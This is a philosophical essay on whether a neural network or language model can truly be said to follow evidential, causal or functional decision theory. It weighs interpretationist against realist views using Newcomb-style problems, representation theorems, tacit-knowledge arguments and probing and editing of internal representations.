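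In Newcomb's problem, the interpreter's choice of states decides whether the same choice by a network looks like maximizing. Suppose the states are "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty". Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each state, so a network that one-boxes isn't maximizing anything sensible. Now suppose the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing pays $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and nothing if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. If the probability of "right" is 0.99, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so a network that one-boxes looks like a maximizer.

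Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem by having the agent rank propositions, including propositions about its own acts, as more or less welcome news. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem behind it. Joyce (2009), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, credits the theory with allowing for the effects of acts on the probabilities of states, and considers Bolker's theorem almost free of the defects of Savage's. The drawback is that preferences now fix only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. Here are two assignments for an agent waiting for the result of a game:

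| Result | Probability, first reading | Utility, first reading | Probability, second reading | Utility, second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.30 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Draw | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.30 | −1 | 0.15 | −2 |

Both assignments rank every possible piece of news about the game in the same order. For instance, "a win or a draw" is worth about 0.43 on the first assignment and 0.35 on the second, and on both it ranks between a win and a draw. But the agent thinks a draw more likely than a win on the first assignment and less likely on the second. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that the agent's preferences would determine which outcome it thinks more likely if it could always imagine something better, but they doubt that people's preferences are like that.

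James Joyce's theorem removes the ambiguity by using facts about which propositions the agent is more confident of, in addition to its preferences. It is also more general than Jeffrey's, because it deals with beliefs and preferences under a supposition. An evidential agent supposes an act by treating it as something it has learned, while a causal agent imagines bringing the act about. The theorem covers both, so satisfying its general axioms doesn't show which kind of agent a network is.

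### Three readings of the same one-boxer

Suppose a network takes only the opaque box when the predictor is 99% accurate. It might follow EDT, or it might follow CDT but believe its choice affects what is in the box, in which case CDT gives the same expected values as EDT: $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Or it might follow CDT, believe the contents are fixed, and value being a one-boxer at more than the $1,000 it gives up.

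Further trials can rule out simple versions of the third reading. If the network values being a one-boxer at $5,000, it should take both boxes once the transparent box holds $6,000, whereas an EDT agent would keep taking one box until the sum passed $980,000. If the predictor's accuracy falls to 50%, the EDT agent should switch to taking both boxes, but the network that values being a one-boxer should not.

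But the interpreter can adjust the third reading to fit. Let a be the predictor's accuracy and k the sum in the transparent box. For an EDT agent, the advantage of one-boxing is (2a − 1) × $1,000,000 − k. For a CDT agent that values being a one-boxer at v, it is v − k. If v always equals (2a − 1) × $1,000,000, the two agents make the same choice at every accuracy and every sum.

The second reading is easier to defend. If a CDT agent's causal beliefs match the correlations, it will choose as EDT recommends in every problem. The obvious test is to state in the prompt that the choice has no influence on what is in the box, which should make such an agent take both boxes. But if the network still takes only one, the interpreter can say that the network doesn't believe the prompt.

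*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper, shows a general way to trade beliefs against values. An interpreter can change the probability of a state and cancel the change by rescaling the utility of everything that happens in that state. For example, halving the probability and doubling the utilities leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

For a "constructivist", who thinks probabilities are only a way of summarizing preferences, such redescriptions all describe the same psychology. The draft defends a stricter test, on which two descriptions are equivalent only if their beliefs and values match up one by one and can still vary independently. The adjusted one-boxer seems to fail this test, because the value it places on one-boxing has to change whenever its estimate of the predictor's accuracy does. If so, it is a genuine rival to the EDT reading, even though no Newcomb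 problem could tell them apart.

### A trilemma, tried on a network

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use difficulties like these to argue against explaining the mind by working out an agent's beliefs and desires from the physical facts, a project that Lewis illustrated with an agent called Karl and they illustrate with one called Karla. They argue that every existing theorem has at least one of three problems: it leaves Karla's beliefs underdetermined, it does not apply to ordinary agents, or it needs information the interpreter cannot get. They think causal decision theory doesn't help, because it usually adds causal beliefs to a theory like Jeffrey's. It therefore keeps the old ambiguity and introduces beliefs that are especially hard to infer from behavior.

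A neural network is easier to study than Karla because researchers can run the same weights again on an altered prompt, and the network will have no memory of the first trial. They can also record or change any of its weights or activations.

Considering what an agent would choose in other situations helps somewhat with underdetermination. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, distinguishes what an agent would choose given different evidence from what it would choose given different options. Representation theorems need facts about choices given different options. To find out how someone ranks their 83rd and 84th favorite options, the interpreter has to imagine them facing only those two. But a person who learned that nearly all their options had vanished would have to rethink how the world works, so their choice might not reveal the preferences they had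 before. Elliott thinks the method is plausible only when the options are slightly restricted.

With a language model, researchers can leave the prompt unchanged and block all but two answers at the output, so the model gets no new information about its options. Even without blocking, the model's output probabilities rank all the possible answers at once, although a less probable answer may just be a less likely piece of text rather than a less preferred act. A network can therefore yield a much fuller ranking than a person can. But the adjusted readings of the one-boxer all imply the same full ranking, so the ranking can't show which reading is correct.

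Examining a network's internals could provide more evidence than observing its choices. Elliott reconstructs an argument of Lewis's about possible worlds that differ only in ways the agent can neither observe nor affect. For three such worlds, one interpretation might assign probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values of 3, 6 and 9, while another assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values of 7, 7 and 5. The probability-weighted average value is 7 in both cases, so no choice can distinguish the interpretations.

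Suppose that one part of the agent's physical state holds its beliefs and another its values. Combining the first interpretation's beliefs with the second's values gives an average of 6, and the opposite combination gives 4.5. In a network, researchers could try to create such combinations by copying internal activity from one run into another. This might separate some interpretations that fit the intact network equally well, but not all of them. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with values of 9, 6 and 3 also average 7, and Elliott shows that recombination can't distinguish this interpretation from the first. He also doubts that the differences in average value would always show up in choices.

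The second problem, that the theorems don't apply to ordinary agents, is probably as serious for networks as for people. Savage's theorem requires preferences about "constant acts", which have the same consequence whatever happens. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that if Karla thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, the theorem requires an act whose consequence is the same whether or not it does. A language model will answer a prompt that describes such an act. But an agent that considers an act impossible may have no preference about it, so the model's answer may not express a preference.

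Less exotic axioms, such as transitivity, fail too. Meacham and Weisberg cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, in which people reliably violated them. A network that picks x over y in one wording and y over x in another lacks the consistent ranking that the theorems require. The interpreter can treat such reversals as noise, as the bit count does, but then she loses the guarantee of uniqueness, which covers only preferences that satisfy the axioms exactly. Meacham and Weisberg add that an approximate fit is interesting only if no equally simple theory fits better. They think several equally simple theories fit humans better, including a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. The same might be true of a network trained on human writing.

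The third problem, missing information, is the easiest to address with networks. Joyce's theorem requires information about which of two propositions the agent is more confident of. An alternative by the philosopher Richard Bradley requires preferences between conditionals, such as "if there's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if there's beef, there will be beer". A restaurant can offer chicken with wine or beef with beer, but it can't offer a choice between the conditionals. One can, however, ask a language model which proposition it is more confident of or which conditional it prefers.

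Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's interpreter can't ask Karla what she believes because, like Davidson's, she starts without knowing the speaker's language. Examining Karla's internal states wouldn't help either, since the interpreter already has all the physical facts but can't tell which state is a belief about the box. Someone who only wants to label a network correctly can rely on ordinary English both to question it and to identify which internal state is that belief. The third problem is therefore fairly mild for people who test language models. It is more serious for a philosopher who says that following EDT *consists in* fitting a pattern of choices, but who can't explain what makes a pattern count as a choice based on beliefs about a predictor without already using the notion of belief.

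### Behaviorists and mentalists about utility

Economists and philosophers had a similar dispute about people long before anyone asked whether a network follows evidential decision theory. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) distinguishes mentalists, who regard degrees of belief and utilities as psychologically real, from behaviorists, who regard them as mere representations of an agent's preferences. Philosophers tend to be mentalists, and economists tend to be behaviorists. Okasha favors mentalism for describing how agents behave, but thinks we need the behaviorist reading to say how they ought to choose. Calling a network evidential is a description, so on his view the mentalist reading should be the better one.

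Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, criticize the particularly strict behaviorism of the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. By that standard, an EDT agent would be no different from a CDT agent whose causal beliefs copied the correlations. Dietrich and List reply that a theory's content often goes beyond the evidence for it. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. The evidence can also grow, and they see no reason in principle to exclude verbal reports or neuroscience.

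Dietrich and List's mentalism is close to realism about networks, but not quite the same. They reject the idea that economists should explain behavior by brain processes instead of mental states. On their view, a network could count as following evidential decision theory because explaining its choices requires talking about its beliefs and preferences, even if no one has identified a mechanism. In a reply, *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that such functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about dispositions to produce certain outputs from certain inputs. If that is right, Dietrich and List's mentalism adds much less to a sophisticated behaviorism than it seems to.

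Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behaviorist reading even for people who want everyday explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A model whose only outcomes are "coffee" and "tea" makes her look inconsistent. A usable model needs much more detailed outcomes, which include things like the caffeine, the meeting and how much tea is left. But two much simpler attitudes explain her choice, a liking for the taste of coffee and a desire to be calm. She may never have formed a preference between the detailed outcomes. Thoma concludes that we should treat the preferences in the model as summaries of choices, which can help us work out the simpler attitudes.

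For a network, this suggests treating "evidential" as a summary too. The explanation of its one-boxing might be something like "it goes for the option that tends to accompany good results". Thoma also values the behaviorist reading because it applies to agents that work very differently inside, including rats and pigeons, which makes it attractive for neural networks. But she concedes that the model's description of the options has to fit what the agent believes about them. Even a behaviorist therefore has to decide whether the network believes the prompt's statement that the boxes are already filled.

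Meacham and Weisberg apply the mentalist's objection to the representation theorems themselves. They point out that a cash machine can be represented as a tireless bank teller without being one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger, but still prefers the acts that keep her safe. A theorem applied to his preferences would return the beliefs and desires he had before the blow. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) likewise says that the theorems give no indication that the probabilities they construct match an agent's degrees of belief.

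An interpretationist will answer that the Holmes story is impossible, because having certain beliefs and desires is just being best interpreted as having them. Meacham and Weisberg expect this answer and ask what supports it. If it is an empirical claim about how beliefs, desires and preferences are connected, they think the psychological evidence is against it. If it is a definition, it may no longer be about belief and desire as we ordinarily understand them. Utility becomes whatever is left of preference after removing belief, and maximizing it is no achievement. The network that values one-boxing at exactly (2a − 1) × $1,000,000 has a utility function of this kind, which nobody would ascribe except to save the claim that the network follows CDT.

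This is a strong objection to relying on the theorems alone. It is weaker against Dennett and Lewis, who never judged an interpretation only by how well it fits an agent's choices.

### What interpretationists can reply

Lewis thought that some contents are more eligible than others because they involve more natural properties. "Green" is a better candidate for what someone means than a gerrymandered property that happens to cover the same observed cases. This counts against the adjusted one-boxer, whose values follow an odd formula, but it counts little against the network that thinks its choice affects the box, because that belief is simple. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also point out that the rival probability functions in Jeffrey's theory needn't differ in naturalness. Even where the reply works, a method that always prefers natural contents would be biased against finding values that look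 gerrymandered to us, and training could have given a network such values.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report that J. Robert G. Williams wants the interpreter to choose beliefs and desires that make the agent as responsive to reasons as possible, not merely coherent. A network trained on a great deal of physics has little reason to think that its choice can change what someone put in a box yesterday, so the second reading does poorly by this standard. Together with the preference for natural values, this makes EDT a much better reading than either CDT one.

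But philosophers disagree about whether following EDT is reasonable. A convinced causal theorist thinks that following EDT is a failure to respond to reasons, so she might find it more charitable to ascribe CDT and one false belief about the box. Interpretationists were supposed to be able to label a network without deciding which decision theory is correct, and this reply puts that at risk.

It is also unclear which beliefs and desires are reasonable for a language model. Williams discusses "bubble" interpretations, on which an agent has almost no confidence in anything beyond its immediate surroundings and doesn't care about it either. Such an interpretation is absurd for a human, but less obviously so for a system whose only input is text. If that system cared about nothing outside the conversation, it would have no interest in the million dollars.

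A third reply is to use the network's own reasoning as evidence. If it writes "the money is already there or not, but agents who take one box usually end up rich", that favors interpreting it as following EDT rather than as believing in backward influence. Researchers can also edit the written reasoning and see whether the choice changes. This is probably the most useful reply in practice, but it creates a problem for interpretationism. If the reasoning is just more behavior, as speech is for Lewis, it has no special authority. An interpretationist who gives it extra weight because it produces the choice has accepted most of the realist's position, that the label depends on how a network arrives at its choices.

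Finally, interpretationists can accept, as Dennett does, that sometimes there is no fact of the matter. Davidson compared choosing between equally good interpretations to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. That comparison fits interpretations that are translations of each other, but "it follows EDT" and "it follows CDT and thinks it can affect the box" attribute different beliefs to the network. Lewis accepted indeterminacy where the agent's own attitudes are confused, as a compulsive thief's desires might be, but he took any more serious kind as a sign that we had not yet found all the constraints on interpretation.

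An interpretationist can easily say that a network with erratic choices follows no decision theory. Indeterminacy is harder to accept when a network's choices are orderly and fit two packages equally well. The interpretationist then has to say that neither label is determinately correct, even if an examination of the network's internals shows that it estimates the contents of the box separately for each act.

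## What must be true inside the network on a realist view?

If we examined a one-boxing network and found that it estimates the contents of the box separately for each act, a realist would have good reason to call it evidential. But realists also have to say how much of a decision theory a network must contain before the label is true. Their answers range from very little to a stored copy of the rule, and philosophers developed most of them in debates about grammar.

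### Fitting and guiding

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two groups of Danish schoolboys who learn English from different grammar books. The books contain different rules but allow exactly the same sentences, so all the boys end up sounding alike. Both sets of rules fit every boy's speech, because a rule fits speech whenever it describes it correctly. To guide speech, a rule must help cause it, so each set guides only the boys who learned it. Both sets also fit the speech of native English speakers, even though these speakers aren't guided by either one.

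An interpretationist requires a decision theory to fit the network well. A realist requires something more like the theory guiding the network. Quine held that a rule guides a speaker only if she knows it and can state it, but few realists would accept that standard. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers wanted an intermediate notion. They thought that native speakers unconsciously follow one set of rules, so one of two equivalent grammars could be right and the other wrong. Quine did not dismiss this idea, but he asked what would count as evidence for it. He argued that if one grammar implicitly guides a speaker and an equivalent one doesn't, the difference must show up somewhere in her dispositions, perhaps in which inferences she accepts.

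Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Asking the speaker which division is right doesn't help because, as Quine points out, we don't understand the question ourselves if we have no test for which parts are real. A similar problem arises when a researcher asks a language model whether it computes its choices evidentially or causally. Even if the model gave the same answer in a thousand runs, that might reflect how it chooses, or only how it uses the words.

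In *Quine and Chomsky*, King rejects most philosophers' view that Chomsky answered Quine, and defends Michael Devitt's approach as a third way. Devitt separates the rules that describe the structure of a language from the rules by which speakers process it. On a similar view of networks, calling a network "evidential" could describe the structure of its choices and leave open how it produces them, which is roughly what interpretationists want.

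### Tacit knowledge

A cyclist rounding a corner fits complicated equations without knowing them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* points out. In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans explained what would make a speaker's relation to her grammar different, and his answer meets Quine's demand for evidence. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One theory of this language has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has twenty-one axioms, one for each word and one for how words combine. The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence.

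For Evans, a speaker tacitly knows the shorter theory if a single state explains how she understands all ten sentences that contain a given name, and likewise for each of the other words. This affects what she can learn and lose. If she forgets one name, she should stop understanding ten sentences at once, whereas a speaker with a hundred separate states could lose any one sentence and keep the rest. Martin Davies later stated the general requirement that the causal structure of the speaker must mirror the structure of derivations in the theory. On Christopher Peacocke's similar account, a psychological theory can be true because the system draws on the information that the theory states, whatever algorithm it uses.

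The same idea applies fairly directly to networks. Ten levels of accuracy for the predictor and ten sums in the transparent box give a hundred versions of Newcomb's problem. One network might store a separate verdict for each version. Another might have a state for each level of accuracy, a state for each sum, and a mechanism that combines them. Both could choose as EDT recommends in every case. But if researchers altered the second network's state for 60% accuracy so that it worked like the state for 50%, the network should switch to two-boxing wherever it had one-boxed at 60%. No single change to the first network would do this.

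### Four demands, from weak to strong

Carrying these views over from language and belief to decision theories gives realists at least four positions.

| Demand | What the network must have inside | Who holds it, or comes close |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | One state or mechanism behind a stable profile of choices | Quine, in his later work on mental states |
| Mirroring | Separate causes for separate parts of the theory, connected as the theory connects them | Evans, Davies and, more loosely, Peacocke |
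| Representation | States that carry information about probabilities and values, which the network uses to compare acts | Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, about belief and desire |
| Explicit rule | A stored statement of the rule, which the network consults | Quine, about guidance |

The common-cause demand comes very close to interpretationism. Quine later compared mental states to diseases, which a doctor can diagnose from their symptoms before anyone has found the germ. Similarly, a realist could say that "evidential" names whatever inside the network produces its pattern of choices. On a loose reading, almost any network meets this demand, because the same weights produce all of its outputs and so are a common cause of all its dispositions. The demand must be narrower to be a meaningful test. It could require, for example, a mechanism that, if changed, would shift the network's choices in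 many Newcomb-like problems together.

A realist may demand that a network's orderly choices have a common cause inside it. A network without one has only dispositions to choose in those ways. On one view, believing something is just being disposed to behave as if it were true. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat this view as a close relative of interpretationism. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that even brittleness is just the fact of breaking easily, not a cause of breaking. So a realist who demands a common cause disagrees with the interpretationist only about networks whose orderly choices have many unrelated causes.

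Mirroring requires more structure, but the states involved may be quite unlike beliefs. Evans contrasted a rat, which may have a state that makes it avoid a poisoned food, with a person who believes that the food is poisonous and can also use that belief to warn a friend or murder an enemy. Under the representation demand, a network's estimate of what its copy will do should be similarly versatile, affecting both its own choice in the dilemma and its answer when asked to predict the copy.

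The demand for an explicit rule is too strong for most purposes. Dennett tells of a programmer who remarked that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark helped predict the program's play, although nothing in the program stated such a rule. A network could likewise have a habit of choosing evidentially without storing a rule for it. And a system that consults a stored rule also needs some means of applying it, which can't always be another stored rule. The demand is also easy to meet in language models, since a user can put the EDT formula in the prompt and a capable model will work through it in writing and choose accordingly. The formula then guides the model in Quine's full sense, but this doesn't show what the model does when nobody gives it the formula.

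The representation demand is probably the best reading of the claim that a network computes its choices evidentially. To apply it, we need to know exactly how the computations differ.

### Conditioning and intervening

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses an extended kind of causal graph to describe the differences between decision theories. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has variables for the agent's decision, the prediction and the payoff. A mechanised graph adds a second variable for each of these, called its mechanism, which sets how likely each value of the original variable is, given the other variables it depends on. The decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. The prediction depends on that rule, so an arrow runs from the rule to the prediction's mechanism.

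An EDT agent conditions on the decision, so learning that it one-boxes gives it evidence about its rule, and therefore about the prediction and the payoff. A CDT agent intervenes on the decision, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the decision provides no evidence about the rule or the prediction. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

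FDT also needs a different graph in the twin dilemma. Physically, the shared source code is a common cause of both agents' policies, so changing one policy would not change the other. FDT instead treats the twin's policy as a logical consequence of the agent's own. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an agent could discover the effects of such logical interventions.

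Their graphs also bring out a distinction that the three formulas leave in the background. In *transparent* Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor has filled the second box only if she predicted that the agent would take it alone on seeing it full. An ordinary EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice is no longer evidence about what it can already see. An "updateless" agent instead evaluates whole decision rules, without conditioning on what it has observed. With a 99% accurate predictor, an agent whose rule is to take both boxes expects $11,000. An agent whose rule is to take one box when it sees the million, and to take the thousand otherwise, expects $990,010. Combining the two distinctions gives six theories:

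| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

EDT and updateful FDT agree on all three problems but disagree about XOR blackmail. Updateless EDT and FDT also agree on all three, and according to MacDermott and colleagues, they seem to disagree only about problems that philosophers suspect are ill-defined. Updateless EDT conditions on the rule and FDT intervenes on it, so a realist will count them as different computations even if the difference hardly ever affects a choice. An interpretationist has little reason to care which of the two a network follows.

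EDT and CDT agents also need different kinds of knowledge. An EDT agent only needs to know correlations, including how likely each outcome is given each of its acts, while a CDT agent needs to know what would happen under interventions. So a network that represents no causal influence could follow EDT but not CDT, at least in the computing sense. But finding causal knowledge inside a network wouldn't show that it follows CDT, because an EDT agent can use a causal graph too.

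### The internal signature

To satisfy the representation demand, an EDT network facing its copy would need the estimates described earlier, one of the copy's choice for each of the network's own acts. It would also need a state that tracks how good each outcome is, and a step that combines this with the estimates and favors the act with the better result. A CDT network would need similar parts, but its estimates of the copy's choice would differ between acts only if it represented its own act as influencing the copy.

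Researchers could test this by changing the network's represented correlation with its copy while holding its represented causal influence fixed. With the payoffs used earlier, lowering the represented probability that the copy makes the same choice from 90% to 70% should make an EDT network switch from cooperating to defecting. A CDT network that represents no causal influence on its copy should defect in both cases.

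An FDT network would also switch if it attributed the match to a shared procedure, so the experiment needs some further conditions:

| What the network represents | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% match because both players run the same procedure | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| 70% match for the same reason | defect | defect | defect |
| 90% match in past records of two unrelated programs | cooperate | defect | defect |
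| 90% match because the other player sees this act and imitates it | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |

Researchers could vary all this in the prompt instead, but the network may not believe the prompt. Changing the internal states directly helps test two of the rival readings of a one-boxer. A causal agent that one-boxes because it thinks its choice affects the box should keep one-boxing when only the represented correlation changes, since that belief is unchanged.

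The agent that values one-boxing at exactly (2a − 1) × $1,000,000 is harder to distinguish from an EDT agent, because its choices change with the predictor's accuracy in the same way. In the EDT network, accuracy affects the choice through the estimate of what is in the box, while in the other network it does so through the value placed on being a one-boxer. If researchers change the represented accuracy but hold the estimate of the box's contents fixed for each act, only the other network's choice should change.

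The test also lets realists weaken their requirement without giving it up. They can require only that the network's choice move in the right direction when the relevant internal state changes, rather than that the network multiply probabilities by utilities, as in the EDT formula. This requirement is much weaker, but it is still a claim about how the network produces its choices.

The experiment may not work on a real network. The network might store correlation and causal influence in a single state, so that nobody could change one without changing the other. It would then have no clear evidential or causal signature, even if its choices were orderly. An edit might also put the network into a condition that no prompt produces, and its behavior there could be a poor guide to how it normally chooses.

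### When does an internal state represent something?

All this assumes that researchers can tell which state represents what. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model that uses some of a network's internal activity to predict a fact, such as whether the sentence the network is processing is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a successful probe isn't enough. They propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

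The first is accuracy, which means that what researchers decode from the state should mostly be true on topics where the model ought to have true beliefs. But many other properties coincide with truth on any usable set of test sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the set included sentences with "not", even after some training on other negated sentences.

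Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. A model that strongly believes a sentence should strongly disbelieve its negation, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. Coherence alone isn't enough, because a representation of what most Westerners believe might pass the same checks. Uniformity requires one method of decoding to work across different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence that current models don't meet this requirement. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that truth can correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity even for closely related statements, such as positive and negative sentences about cities.

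The last criterion is use, which requires the model to rely on the state in producing its output, in a way that suits a belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, researchers ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain, then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

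For a network in the twin dilemma, accuracy would mean that the decoded estimate follows the match rate when the prompt clearly states one. Coherence would mean, for instance, that if the decoded probability of the copy cooperating, given that the network cooperates, is 90%, the decoded probability of the copy defecting in that case is 10%. Uniformity would mean that the same decoding works for predictors and employers as well as copies. The editing experiment tests use.

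These criteria are not purely realist. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that many accounts of belief require no internal representation. They look inside language models mainly because the behavioral evidence is limited and access to the internals is almost perfect. They also want the representation to be useful to people studying the model, so they call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A network that tracked its copy's likely act by a different method in every kind of problem would fail the uniformity test, but a realist might still call it evidential.

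Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about representation in general. They argue that language models meet five conditions taken from rival philosophical theories: their internal states carry information about the world, affect the output, support recognizable reasoning, match the structure of what they represent, and result from selection, namely training.

Their main example is a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes of its internal activity classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the internal representation of a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Another example is closer to what EDT requires: models trained on the output of a process with hidden states learned to represent how probable each hidden state was, given the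 output so far. If networks can do this, their design doesn't seem to rule out a graded estimate of a copy's act.

But the evidence is mixed. Some researchers think the Othello model computes its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules of thumb. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argued that there was no good general reason to think the units and layers of deep networks stand for individual aspects of their subject. The editing experiments provide evidence of representation for the features tested, but they don't show that other features researchers look for will be there.

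A network can represent the world without having a decision theory. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models' dispositions to act are stable enough for the models to have beliefs and desires, because small changes in a prompt can change what a model does. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own goals. If so, a realist might have to say that the same weights produced an agent that follows evidential decision theory in one conversation and an agent that follows causal decision theory in the next.

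### A machine that looks up its answers

The best-known reason for interpretationists to accept any of these demands is the argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block 1981) that behavior isn't enough. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. Given an opening sentence, a machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. For each later reply, it does the same with the whole exchange so far. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

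If the programmers worked out what EDT recommends in every Newcomb-like problem that anyone could type in an hour, and stored the answers, the machine would have an evidential agent's dispositions across all those problems. On Block's line of reasoning, it still wouldn't follow EDT, because it would only look up stored answers.

If that is right, interpretationism is false as it stands, but the realist gains little. The stored answers all come from the programmers' work, but they have no common cause inside the machine, and changing one entry would change only one choice. The machine therefore fails even the narrower form of the common-cause demand. Block claims only that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligence, and he admits that he can't say much about the "richness" his machine lacks.

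Dennett replies that such a machine is not physically feasible. Block himself calculates that if there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the list has 10^1500 entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A real system that behaved so well would need to generate its answers somehow, so Dennett takes the behavior itself as good evidence of suitable internals.

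Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He says that if interpretationists rule the machine out by requiring a system to avoid an explosion of stored cases, they have put a condition on internal processing and conceded his point. His reply seems right against anyone who holds that following EDT just *consists in* having certain dispositions, but it has less force against someone who only wants to label networks that exist.

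Dennett's reply gets weaker, though, as the behavior gets narrower. Nobody could store every possible conversation, but a network could easily store answers to every question in DTBench, or to a few thousand standard versions of Newcomb's problem, so it might be answering them from a lookup table. Dennett's argument applies only when the network also handles problems and wordings that its training couldn't have covered one by one.

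Block has another example that doesn't depend on storage, in which a machine calculates the path of every particle in a philosopher's body and uses the results to make a robot behave just as the philosopher would. Block thinks, a little tentatively, that the machine is calculating trajectories rather than doing philosophy. Language models raise a similar puzzle when they continue a text in a character's voice. If a model writes the part of an evidential decision maker, it may well have internal states that track what the character expects given each act. Those states would satisfy much of the representation demand, but it isn't obvious whether they would make the model an evidential decision maker or only the character.

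### Systems built differently

Critics of realism worry that it would deny a psychology to anything that works differently from us. Block tries to answer them by imagining Martians who behave just like humans. Human minds might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while Martian minds might first translate the sentences into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. This is consistent with his view, which rules out one kind of processing but doesn't require any particular kind.

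Stronger realists, who require internal representations, have to be more careful not to exclude agents merely because they work differently. Many algorithms could meet the representation requirement, whether they run on neurons or silicon. A Martian, a human and a network could all meet it if each had states that tracked the right things and combined them in roughly the right way. A realist who also insisted on a particular format, such as sentences in a mental language or a single direction in a network's activity, would be open to the charge of excluding agents unfairly.

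If humans turned out to have nothing like these states, a realist about decision theories could say that humans don't follow evidential decision theory (EDT), as many people already think. This would be little problem for the realist, because "evidential decision theory" gets its meaning from a formula, not from human examples. Block has a harder time with a similar question about his lookup machine. He says that if "intelligence" refers to whatever humans do, and humans turned out to work like the machine, he would have to call the machine intelligent, but that he has no reason to think they do.

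### Representations as theoretical posits

The realist's internal facts may also depend on interpretation. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, argues that we should believe in neural representations only to the extent that we have good support for theories that mention them. Other philosophers had claimed that neuroscientists now simply observe representations. Drayson replies that brain scanners detect changes in blood oxygen, from which scientists infer neural activity. An electrode can measure a single neuron more directly, but scientists need further theory to say that the neuron's activity represents anything.

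She is writing about organisms. Networks avoid the first problem, because researchers can read every activation exactly, but they still have the second, because the activations aren't labeled to show which ones concern the copy.

*What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* shows how much choice there can be in saying what a neural state represents. Some brain cells fire when an animal is in a particular place, and neuroscientists say that they represent its location. But their activity also correlates with the direction in which the animal is about to turn, so calling them representations of location privileges one correlation over another. The paper proposes that philosophers can explain why such talk is useful without settling what the property of representation is, or whether it exists. A realist about decision theories can't set those questions aside so easily, because on the representation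 demand the truth of "this network is evidential" depends on what the network's states represent.

The same ambiguity will almost certainly arise in the twin dilemma. Because the network resembles its copy, a state that tracks whether the copy will cooperate will also correlate with whether the network itself is about to cooperate. Researchers using a probe could easily find the network's own inclination and mistake it for an estimate of the copy's act. Editing that state would change the choice even in a CDT network, so they might wrongly conclude that the network uses evidential decision theory.

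Researchers can test for this mistake by changing the payoffs. If cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 2 whatever the copy does, an estimate of the copy's act is irrelevant, so editing that estimate should not affect the choice, while editing an inclination to cooperate still should. They can also ask the edited network to predict its copy's act and see whether the prediction has changed.

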